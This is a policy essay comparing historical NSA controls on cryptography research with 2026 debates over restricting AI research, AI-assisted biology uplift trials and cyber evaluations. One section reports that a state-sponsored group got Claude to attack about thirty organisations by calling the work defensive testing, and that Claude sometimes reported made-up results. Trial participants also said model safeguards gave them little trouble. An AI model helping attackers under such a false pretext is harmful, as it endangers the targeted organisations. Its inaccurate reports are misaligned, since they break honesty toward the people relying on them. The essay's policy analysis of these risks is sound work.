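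The secrecy orders of 1978 had a firmer legal basis in a 1951 law on patent applications. George Davida faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he explained his encryption device to anyone except federal agents. Wallerstein notes that the Patent Office gave Davida no reason, no end date and no indication of how to appeal. The engineers who had designed the voice scrambler received a similar order for a product they were about to sell. Such orders apply only to people who seek patents, so they would not cover most of what matters in AI, where developers usually keep valuable training methods secret.

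### How voluntary review worked

Bobby Inman became director of the NSA on the day Meyer wrote his letter. He thought only governments and drug dealers bought encryption, so he went to California to ask academics why they cared about it. They told him that businesses would soon need it to protect their computers. He still worried that foreign governments would adopt ciphers the NSA could not break.

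An internal panel gave Inman three options: do nothing, ask Congress for new powers, or seek voluntary cooperation. He first sought a law modelled on the one that keeps nuclear weapons research secret. The NSA's historian called the bill "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted to free American trade from Pentagon restrictions and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom. Inman also complained publicly that the government had too little power over private cryptography. But by 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying the export rules to publications was unconstitutional, according to Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*, so Inman was left with voluntary cooperation.

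The Public Cryptography Study Group, formed in 1980, had nine members, among them mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's own general counsel. They rejected compulsory review partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the agency needed. In 1981 they recommended this procedure instead:

1. The NSA consults the technical societies and announces which subjects it wants to see.
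2. An author sends a manuscript to the agency at the same time as to a journal.
3. The agency returns it promptly with any proposed changes, cuts or delays, and explains them as far as it can.
4. An author who disagrees can ask for a second opinion from a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
5. The author and the journal remain free to ignore the advice.

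Davida wrote the group's only dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applies to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory, and that the NSA would cite the group's report to justify more control. Susan Landau, a mathematician who later wrote a history of the export rules with Diffie, was also uneasy. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, she compared the agreement with the controls that physicists had worked under since Los Alamos and biologists since 1976.

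Review never became compulsory, and the voluntary scheme caused little friction. The field then had a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year, so the 46 papers the NSA had handled by 1982 were a substantial share. Two of them raised concerns, which the agency and the authors resolved.

The NSA was not satisfied with voluntary review, because it feared that a "blockbuster" paper, a radical advance, would still be published. Voluntary review is weakest in that case, since an author with a great discovery has the most to gain from publishing it. Hellman later admitted that he had stopped asking what was right and listened to his ego. Reviewers can also fail to recognize a breakthrough. The NSA had approved Ron Rivest's application for a grant that helped to pay for RSA, because the wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". After *Scientific American*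 described RSA in August 1977, 7,000 people wrote to MIT to ask for the technical report.

Accounts differ on when the scheme ended. The National Research Council described it in 1996 as still in effect, while Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it had lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. Both could be true if the procedure stayed available after most authors had stopped using it. A single agency could read nearly everything that a few dozen colleagues wrote, but it could not keep up once banks, software companies and hobbyists joined the field.

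### Grants, standards and NSDD-189

The agency had more success where researchers needed something from the government. In 1980 it told the National Science Foundation that publishing research proposed by Rivest and by Leonard Adleman would harm national security, and offered to fund the work itself. Adleman feared that his results would be classified. The foundation gave him the grant, but he had to hand over any result that might need classifying and then wait up to 60 days before publishing it. MIT negotiated different wording for Rivest.

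Technical standards gave the NSA another way to influence cryptography, because companies hesitated to sell ciphers that the government had not approved. The agency tried to persuade IBM to shorten the keys of the planned national standard from 64 bits to 48, and the two compromised on 56. Removing eight bits from a key makes an eavesdropper's search for it 256 times easier.

In 1982 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that a policy of "security through secrecy" would eventually weaken American technology enough to harm security. President Reagan adopted much of this view in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in September 1985. Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and an agency that needs to keep them secret should classify them. Existing statutes, including the export laws,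 still apply. The directive defines fundamental research as work that scientists ordinarily publish and share, in contrast to proprietary research. It therefore gives substantial protection to a university laboratory with a federal grant, but none to an AI company that funds its own research and keeps the results private.

Inman eventually decided he had worried about the wrong thing. Few people outside governments wanted strong encryption at first, so the NSA lost less foreign intelligence than it had expected. By 2014, after spies stole parts of the design of the F-35 fighter, he said he would now ask how quickly the academics could get their systems into use. A 1981 study for the NTIA had already argued that poorly protected civilian networks might be a growing danger to national security.

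### What a training insight is worth

A training insight is the part of AI most like an encryption algorithm. Suppose somebody finds a way to train a model with half the computation. By Denain and Wu's formula, a developer planning a run of 10²⁶ operations would save between $60 million and $280 million. The method might fit on one page, and the developer could use it again in every later run. But a reader would still need the chips to do the remaining half of the computation, so publishing the insight helps rival companies and governments much more than it helps criminals.

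Unlike the cryptographers of 1977, who wanted to publish over the government's objections, the leading American AI companies already keep their most valuable methods secret for commercial reasons, as Anthropic did when it withheld evidence from METR's published assessment. If Congress required AI researchers to submit their papers for review, the burden would fall mainly on universities and on the minority of company research that still appears in journals. Reviewers would never see the methods that save the most computation. The rule also wouldn't bind DeepSeek or Moonshot, which publish a good deal.

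Commercial secrecy also has limits, because rivals can learn from a product that an idea works. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and disclosed little about its training. The following January, DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, and described its training method. Knowing that a long stage of reinforcement learning could work probably helped researchers a lot in deciding what to try next.

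In the best-known experiment in voluntary restraint, OpenAI withheld a model rather than an insight. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. It published a paper on the design but held back the full model, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce spam and false news. It released larger versions in stages while it watched for misuse, and published the largest in November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. By August, two computer scientists from Brown University had already trained and released their own version using about $50,000 worth of computing.

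The staged release let OpenAI find out how people would use a new technology while giving up little, though critics at the time accused it of seeking publicity. It also showed that a developer could publish a paper and withhold the model. The NSA's reviewers could not have offered Rivest that option, because the RSA paper contained everything a reader needed to implement the system. Nobody can match a frontier model today for $50,000, so the ease of copying GPT-2 is a poor guide to the present.

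### Proposals to classify AI research

Mark and Scher examine a much stronger measure, which would let federal agencies classify AI methods even if private researchers discovered them. Anyone who published a classified method would face the same penalties as for disclosing other classified information. Mark and Scher pair this with requiring government approval to release models, and compare chips to fissile material and algorithms to nuclear science. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that advanced AI could escape human control. They discuss classification as an example without specifically endorsing it, and the institute's page for the paper, Mark (2025), *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, presents the analysis as a starting point.

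Their model is the Atomic Energy Act. Since 1946, information about making nuclear weapons has been "born classified", or secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person is a professor with no government funding. This is much stricter than what cryptographers accepted in 1981.

Mark and Scher also recall that physicists began keeping research secret before any government required it. From 1940 Leo Szilard and others agreed to withhold papers that might help Germany build a bomb. One contained a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Withholding the correct figure may have set back the German weapons programme, and the history of cryptography has no equally good example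 of secrecy working. But it worked only because the Germans made a mistake, and a competent rival could have got the correct figure without seeing the paper.

The act's later effect is harder to judge. Mark and Scher observe that there have been no widely publicised reports of a non-state group having a nuclear weapon, but this is probably due more to the difficulty of making enriched uranium and plutonium than to secrecy. In 1979 a magazine, *The Progressive*, used public sources to prepare an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Under the act, a court blocked publication, but it lifted the order after a newspaper printed similar information and made the restraint pointless.

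A law to classify AI research would be a prior restraint on publication, so it would probably survive only if officials persuaded a court that out-of-control AI is a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic research strongly and commercial research perhaps less strongly. Congress would also have to pass a new law, and Mark and Scher doubt that agencies could write and revise the rules as fast as AI changes.

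Most training insights would fail that test. A method that halves the cost of training harms nobody until someone buys the chips, trains a dangerous model and misuses it. Davida's objection is also stronger for AI than it was for cryptography, because the same improvement benefits both translation programs and hacking tools. Officials would have a stronger case for restricting a result that is dangerous as soon as somebody reads it, such as a practical way to break the encryption that banks use.

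### The NSA and the AI companies in 2026

AI companies began producing results of roughly that kind in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks its researchers had found with an early Mythos model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both.

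HAWK is a candidate for post-quantum cryptography, which covers methods that should withstand future quantum computers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought powerful new attack tools had come at nearly the best possible time. The world was choosing replacements for RSA and similar systems, so the tools could expose weak candidates before anyone depended on them.

The next findings stayed secret, although US agencies announced on 2 December that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), three federal bodies, including the NSA, jointly said that there was no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic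 systems protecting sensitive information". The two statements are compatible if the danger is serious but some way off.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop both their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The weaknesses do not affect the official post-quantum standards, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027.

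They did not mention a pause or a request from the NSA, which journalists reported from unnamed sources. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the first detailed account, which *The New York Times* published on 3 December. Some weeks earlier, the NSA had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency.

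Two later reports differ on whether the companies complied. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, but VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had.

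Reuters' two sources were more definite in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News. They said all three companies had paused, Google in November and, according to one source, Anthropic in October. They also said the NSA was considering three further rules: security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, a first look for the NSA at any significant code-breaking result, and limits on what customers can do with commercial models. Reuters could not establish whether these rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

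Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to confirming the request on the record. He said on a podcast that how such work proceeds, and who sees the results, was a decision the government "correctly has decided they get to make". The pause may be narrower than it sounds. Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the basis of several post-quantum standards, on 30 November, about two months after it had reportedly stopped. It may have finished that research before the pause, or the NSA may have exempted it.

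### What a request to a few companies can achieve

Few people are involved in 2026, as in 1981, when cryptography was a small field. The two cases differ in who makes the decision and at what stage.

| | Voluntary review, from 1981 | Classification on the nuclear model | Reported NSA request, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate | Dozens of academics, each deciding alone | Everyone in the country who does the listed research | The managers of three companies |
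| When officials step in | Once the paper is written | At the moment of discovery | Before the research happens |
| Penalty for refusing | None | Prosecution | None announced |
| Appeal | A committee of five | The courts | None known |
| Effect on outsiders | None | They cannot legally publish the same result | Hosted models may refuse to help them |

A chief executive can halt a company's research programme in an afternoon, but no university president could have done that to Hellman's work. Companies also have more to fear from refusing a government request. In June the Commerce Department had given Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw two models, and a company with that experience is unlikely to treat a request from the NSA as optional. The Supreme Court held in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that informal government pressure on booksellers can amount to censorship, but a court can rule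 on such pressure only if somebody sues, and a company that prefers good relations with officials won't sue.

Secrecy also helped the NSA. Hellman and his colleagues learned that they could win the argument as long as it took place in public, where newspapers sided with them. According to VandeHei, the 2026 discussions began in the summer and stayed private for months. He compares the NSA's wider scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", though he praises the handling of encryption as smart and proactive.

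The government's most important new power is over the tools researchers use. In 1981 a cryptographer who ignored the NSA needed only paper and colleagues to keep working. Someone who wants a frontier model's help to attack a cipher now depends on a company that can make the model refuse. By influencing three providers, the government can therefore slow down thousands of people it has never contacted, including defenders trying to find weaknesses before attackers do.

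This arrangement does not cover open-weight models or foreign developers. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research themselves. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. He is probably right in the long run. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses, separately and within months of each other, which suggests that a third company with a similar model could do the same. The public announcement makes the search easier, because rivals now know that there is something to find and that it is not in the post-quantum standards.

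How much the secrecy is worth depends on how long users take to change their encryption. If the change takes *M* months and a hostile rival needs *R* months to make the same discovery, then

months of exposure = *M* − *R*

as long as *R* is smaller than *M*. Publishing the attack at once would make *R* zero. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are about 90 days behind American ones. If the same lag holds for code-breaking, *R* is three months. For Anthropic and OpenAI, which expect to need about seven months, secrecy would cut the exposure to four. For a hospital network that needs five years, it would cut 60 months to 57. Publication might also persuade slow organisations to move faster, while a rival that lacks the chips might need much longer than three months.

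This calculation supports withholding a result for a while, as the companies have done, but it does not by itself support stopping the research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for work on the foundations of cryptography, insists on that distinction in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She accepts that researchers should delay disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use. But people trust a cipher because experts have attacked it for years and failed, so she thinks that slowing research would leave everyone relying on untested systems. No one can assume, either, that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is the standard view among cryptographers. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed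 to a pause but cited her in their joint statement, which suggests that they wanted the pause to end.

The best reason for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work and use it to break encryption. If a company cannot protect its results, any discovery it makes can be stolen, so the safest course is not to make it. That reason weakens as the companies improve their security. Meanwhile, a source told Reuters that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, or two-thirds of the supposed 90-day lead.

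In 1977 the NSA wanted to keep strong ciphers from foreigners, but secrecy would have kept them from American companies too. Hiding an attack is different, because it protects everyone who still uses the vulnerable system. But the NSA also breaks codes, and a right to see every new attack first would let it use the attack before telling anyone. Under the reported clearance rule, some foreign cryptographers could also lose access to their own work once officials had classified it, according to one of Reuters' sources.

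A pause that covered only attacks on the older systems would sacrifice fairly little, since the NSA has already urged organisations to stop using them. Research on the post-quantum standards is more urgent. According to Goldwasser, the new attack that Anthropic published in November would need quantum computing on an astronomical scale to threaten anything in use. If someone later found a practical attack, every bank and hospital that had just changed its encryption would have to change it again.

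## Whether catastrophic misuse justifies stricter controls

People who want strict rules for AI can concede that the encryption controls were a mistake. They argue that encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, and that the worst it did to governments was to deprive them of intelligence. A capable AI model might give someone the means to kill a great many people. Controls that were out of proportion to the harm in 1995 could therefore be justified now.

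This argument works only if encryption did limited harm, AI could do far more harm, and the controls would prevent a good part of it.

### What encryption cost the state

Officials in the 1990s predicted that encryption would cause much worse harm than lost intelligence. In 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told a Senate committee that uncrackable encryption would let drug lords, spies and terrorists "communicate about their crimes and their conspiracies with impunity". He expected police to miss some of the worst attacks as a result.

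Part of this prediction can be checked against the federal courts' annual wiretap reports, which began counting encrypted wiretaps in the early 2000s. Until the report for 2012, they listed none in which encryption had kept investigators from the plain text. The count leaves out wiretaps that the police never requested because they expected to learn nothing, and in those years most phones did not encrypt messages by default. Even so, the loss was much smaller than Freeh had feared, and Bobby Inman came to believe that the NSA's losses abroad were also much smaller than feared.

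That record is a good reason to distrust officials who predict catastrophe without showing their evidence. It can't establish what a particular AI model can do, but the public now has more evidence on that question. The Clinton administration kept its evidence on foreign encryption secret, whereas several groups have published controlled trials of AI.

Encryption can harm people as well as protect them. Ransomware gangs break into a network, encrypt the owner's files and demand payment for the key, using the same public-key methods that officials once tried to restrict. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. The harm was serious but fell far short of mass death, so the misuse of encryption still differs in scale from the feared misuse of AI.

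### Novices in the laboratory

The most direct evidence on biological weapons comes from a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work out for themselves how to do five tasks. Together, the tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, in this case a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The researchers randomly chose 77 participants to use leading AI models, without the usual misuse filters, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The researchers taught participants only safety and how to use the models.

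Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks. With so few successes, the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further on average before failing. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users had a lower opinion of the models at the end than in the second week.

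A trial of computer-based tasks found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate (95 per cent interval 2.6 to 6.9) as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that both groups took, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Nearly 90 per cent of participants said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble. The sample was small, and ten people did most of the written work, but the effect is too large to be explained by chance.

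The gap between the two trials is usually attributed to tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only by doing laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that this explained only part of the gap. Working for the biosecurity group SecureBio with researchers from RAND, they reviewed the AI group's notebooks and conversations for one task. In the original analysis, 56 people had asked for the right materials but only 12 had finished, so most seemed to have failed at the lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had actually used the right materials and method, and 12 of those (41 per cent) succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, and the researchers report that 2026 models no longer make the same mistakes.

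Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), of SecureBio, draw on their own experience at the bench to argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience is a weak defence, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The reanalysis partly supports them, but it also leaves a sizeable practical obstacle, since more than half of the people with a correct plan still failed. Someone with a 41 per cent chance at each of three such stages would complete all three about 7 per cent of the time. However, a determined group would have longer than eight weeks and could keep trying.

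Both trials studied novices, who may not be the people to worry about most. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground with nerve gas. It had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill at random, and its earlier attempts to use biological weapons had failed. A model that helped such a group correct its remaining mistakes could be more dangerous than one that taught beginners. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. Because Claude is a hosted model, Anthropic could see those conversations and block them.

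Better laboratory results would not lead to a proportional increase in attacks. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. They presumably expected a smaller increase in outbreaks because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and luck. No laboratory trial described here found close to a fivefold benefit, and the upper end of the range in Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate was 2.62. The possibility of catastrophe is therefore a reasonable inference from the information models contain, but nobody has yet demonstrated it.

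### Kimi K3 against the closed models

Hacking ability is easier to measure because testers can let a model attack a simulated network without endangering anyone. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot released its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results.

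In one test, each model tried to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, with credit for partial progress. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then, had scored 24 per cent. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, in which attackers can run any code they choose on the target. The best closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

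The other test was a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI had earlier used it on GPT-5.5 and an early Mythos model. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards were on and did not stop it from attacking.

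One success in ten is a poor record for a security consultant, but an attacker can simply run the model again. If each attempt has an independent chance *q* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 10 per cent, the chance of at least one success is 65 per cent after ten attempts and 90 per cent after 22. Real attackers would do worse, because the simulated network was deliberately built with a way in and had no defenders to notice failed attempts. Repeated attempts also don't help when the model can't do the task, as was the case for Kimi K3 with the most serious browser attacks.

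These results give a rough idea of how long closed models keep a lead in hacking. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 got as far through the simulated network as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI reported in April that an early Mythos model was the first to complete the attack, and Kimi K3 did so by July, though much less reliably. Together, these suggest a lag of three to seven months, close to Epoch AI's estimate of four months for general ability.

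Closed models have since become more capable. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberate way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

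AISI listed many reasons for caution. It had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than intended. The result is still a clear advance on July's. Woodward and Rogoyski's August claim that AI did not yet create access to networks with sound security is now harder to defend.

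### Attacks outside the laboratory

Criminals and spies already use AI agents. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group got Claude to attack about thirty organisations by telling it that the work was defensive testing. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the detailed work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check Claude's reports because they sometimes contained made-up results.

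By late 2026 such attacks had become common. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. The tools work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run at scale.

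The agency also stressed that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel." It said that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and that the attacks were noisy enough to detect easily, though later tools might be quieter. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also says it does not expect AI to give attackers new aims. Most criminals want money, and causing a catastrophe would not help a gang collect a ransom.

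So far, AI has mostly increased the amount of a familiar harm. That can justify better security and perhaps some limits on access, but not treating every capable model like a weapon of mass destruction. But the November account describes past attacks, while the December test measured what newer models could do. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published the same day as that test, Peter Haigh wrote that frontier models' progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

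### Patching software and protecting people

Software makers can fix flaws in their products. Once users install a fix, any attack that relied on the flaw stops working, and copying the fix to a billion devices costs almost nothing. A model that finds flaws is therefore useful to both attackers and defenders, and defenders gain the most if they can use it first. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that Linux developers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month.

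The difficulty is getting people to install the corrections. Two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft published a fix for the flaw the attack used, but many organisations had not installed it. Hospitals and factories also run old machines that they cannot update without stopping work. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker can run an unreliable agent on someone else's network and lose nothing if it breaks something, while the network's owner has to be far more careful. The attackers' advantage may shrink as defensive tools improve and programmers fix the backlog of old flaws, so even a short delay in the spread of a hacking model could be valuable.

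Defences against a biological attack cannot be rolled out as quickly as a software update. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna had designed a vaccine within days. Regulators did not authorise the first widely used vaccines until December, and immunising most people in rich countries took much of the following year. Trials, manufacturing and distribution took up that time, and a better AI model can shorten them much less than it can shorten design. An attacker does not need to run trials or deliver billions of doses. In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei cited Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up those vaccines, as an example of how slow defence is even when it goes well.

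The contrast isn't absolute. Masks and better ventilation work against many diseases even before anyone has identified the germ, and attackers also face practical obstacles, as the laboratory trial showed.

The two fields also differ in who the defenders are. The companies behind July's open letter on open weights, and the security specialists who protested against the Fable order, argued that defenders need the best models. That argument is strong in software, because anyone who maintains a program is a defender and officials could not vet them all. Far fewer laboratories can develop a vaccine, and regulators already know most of them. With modular training, a developer could give only those laboratories access to a model's virology knowledge, which would hinder defence much less than a similar restriction on hacking skills. It would still hinder some ordinary medical research, which draws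 on the same knowledge.

### What an extra model adds

Harm that people could have done just as easily without a model should not be attributed to it. Marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what existing tools allow, is therefore a better basis for a rule than the worst thing a model could help someone do. A model may explain dangerous biology fluently and still add nothing to what a library offers. Hong and colleagues measured marginal risk directly by giving the comparison group internet access. Most other tests of biological knowledge have no such group. Turner (2026), who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, asks in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* how far such tests are from estimating real danger.

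Whether catastrophic misuse justifies stricter controls depends on what officials compare a new model with. If they compare each model with the one before it, a large danger can build up without any single release looking alarming. Ten releases that each raise the chance of an attack by 10 per cent would together multiply it by 2.6. Comparing every model with the internet alone avoids this problem, but it exaggerates what a ban on one more model would prevent when an equally capable model is already public.

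The two comparisons suit different decisions. The internet is the right baseline for judging how much danger AI has created in total, and so how much to spend on vaccines or network security. A decision about whether to block a particular release should instead use the best model that anyone can already download. By that standard, publishing the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra might add a great deal of risk.

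The answer also depends on how well a hosted model's safeguards work. If nearly everyone can get round them, as participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial reported for the 2025 models, publishing the weights adds less danger than it seems to. Publishing the weights adds more danger when the hosted model's safeguards are stronger.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula combines the size of a possible disaster with the effectiveness of a control:

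deaths averted = *p* × *L* × *s* × *T*

Here *p* is the yearly chance of a disaster without the control, *L* is the number of deaths it would cause, *s* is the share of that risk which the control removes, and *T* is the number of years before the control stops working, for example because an equally capable model becomes public. The following figures are invented to show how the formula behaves. Suppose that *p* is 1 per cent, *L* is one million, *s* is 30 per cent and *T* is two years:

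0.01 × 1,000,000 × 0.30 × 2 = 6,000

On these assumptions, the control prevents an expected 6,000 deaths, which would justify considerable expense and inconvenience. The other rows change one or two of the figures.

| Yearly chance | Deaths in a disaster | Share prevented | Duration | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 million | 30% | 2 years | 6,000 |
| 1% | 1 million | 30% | 7 months | 1,750 |
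| 1% | 1 million | 3% | 2 years | 600 |
| 1% | 1 million | 0% | 2 years | 0 |
| 1% | 100 million | 0% | 2 years | 0 |

As the share of disasters a control prevents approaches zero, so does its benefit, even if each disaster would be a hundred times worse. Severity alone therefore cannot justify a control that does not work. Even if Freeh was entirely right about terrorists, the export rules would have done little to stop them, because strong foreign encryption products were easy to get.

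Supporters of strict controls can reasonably reply that the share of the risk a control removes is rarely exactly zero. If a disaster could kill a billion people, a control that removed only 1 per cent of the risk would avert 200,000 expected deaths over two years. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody can measure a share that small, and it could just as well be negative. A rule that kept a model from vaccine researchers might add more expected deaths than it averted. If the assumed disaster is large enough, the case for almost any restriction depends on whether the guess is plus or minus 1 per cent.

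The calculation should also include the harm caused by the control. If the restricted model would have sped up medical research enough to save 3,000 lives a year, withholding it for two years would lead to 6,000 more deaths and cancel the whole benefit in the first row.

By this formula, an American ban on publishing a model no better than Kimi K3 would prevent almost no harm. Keeping a more dangerous closed model secret could prevent a large share of the risk, but only until an open-weight model caught up. If that took three to seven months, the same lag as for hacking, secrecy would avert 750 to 1,750 deaths on the assumptions above. The benefit would be larger if China also held back its most dangerous models, because open-weight models would then take longer to catch up.

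Some controls on physical materials do not depend on who has the weights. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous organism, whichever model the customer used, and Gounder sees gaps in the American rules on this. These checks would still be useful after somebody published a better model. If closing the gaps also removed 30 per cent of the risk for ten years, the same formula would give 30,000 expected deaths averted. Ten years may be optimistic, because attackers would look for ways around the checks.
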